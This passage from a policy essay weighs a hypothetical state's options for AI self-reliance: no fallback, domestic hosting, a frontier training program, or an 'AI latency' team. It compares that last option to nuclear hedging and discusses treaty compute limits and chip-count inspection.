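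| Yearly risk | No fallback | Hosting and testing | Frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.20 billion | $0.28 billion | $5.04 billion |
| 5% | $0.50 billion | $0.40 billion | $5.10 billion |
| 20% | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $5.40 billion |

The table gives the expected cost per year, including losses. Whether 3.3% is a realistic risk depends on the timing of withdrawals and attacks. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a withdrawal each year and a serious attack every two years. If they were unrelated, an attack would begin during an 18-day outage, like the one in June, in only about 0.5% of years. For a 90-day wait like ENISA's, the figure would be about 2.5%, which is still too low to justify the spending.

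But withdrawals and attacks are related, because the neighbor can learn of a withdrawal from the news. If it attacked during just one withdrawal in five, the risk would be 4%, and hosting would be worth its cost. The case for a fallback is therefore much stronger for a state with a watchful enemy than for one that mainly fears criminals.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, some of which favors the frontier program. A successful program could earn money from customers, support secret operations, shorten the lag and strengthen Carvia's position in negotiations. A loss can also be too large to treat as an average. If the losses grew in the same proportions and the yearly risk were 10%, the step up to a frontier program would be worth the money if a withdrawal during an attack cost at least $240 billion. A war could cost that much, though a frontier model alone would not prevent one.

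The sum also leaves out several points against the program. The program would protect nobody for its first few years and might never reach the frontier. Carvia might also have to withdraw from the deal to start it, which would cause the cutoff the program was meant to insure against. The $5 billion figure is probably too low, since Anthropic spent nearly that much on training alone in 2025. Hosting, however, is worth more than the sum allows, because Carvia could use its own model every day on code too secret to send abroad.

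### Keeping the ability to restart

The sum also treats a frontier program as something a state either has or lacks. Scholars of nuclear weapons call a position in between "latency", meaning that a state could build a weapon fairly quickly but hasn't. In 2002, Ariel Levite called deliberately holding this position "nuclear hedging", with a weapon anywhere from several weeks to a few years away. Japan is the usual example. It can enrich uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, but it has no bomb, and international inspectors watch its facilities.

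The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits this because it does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes. The 2015 deal with Iran regulated latency directly, with limits meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

Latency can give a state leverage. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a moderate amount puts a state in the best bargaining position, because a state far from a bomb can't credibly threaten to build one, while a state very close to it can't credibly promise to stop.

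In AI, latency would mean keeping a team that regularly trains modest models, along with clean data and enough chips. Carvia could probably do this for tens of millions of dollars a year, since South Korea's training run used at most about 1,500 chips. But AI latency fades faster than nuclear latency, so the team could not stop training for long. Each year it costs less to catch up with an old model but more to catch up with the frontier.

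Whether a treaty of restraint would allow this depends on how much computing it lets a training run use. South Korea's A.X K1 has 33 billion parameters active at a time and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24, so it would rule out even a model like this one. It would also require the 64 chips for Kimi K3 to be kept in a monitored facility. A US export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under a treaty with that limit, Carvia could train a model with fifty times as much computing as A.X K1.

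A provider would worry that Carvia might secretly train a frontier model on its hosting chips, because the same chips can do both jobs. Limiting the number of chips would address most of that worry. A training run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 1,500 similar chips more than 16 years. A treaty could let Carvia keep a declared and inspected cluster of 1,500 chips, and the provider would have plenty of warning if Carvia tried to expand it. But the provider would also know during negotiations that Carvia couldn't soon train a frontier model on so few chips, so the cluster would give Carvia a fallback and a trained team but very little leverage.
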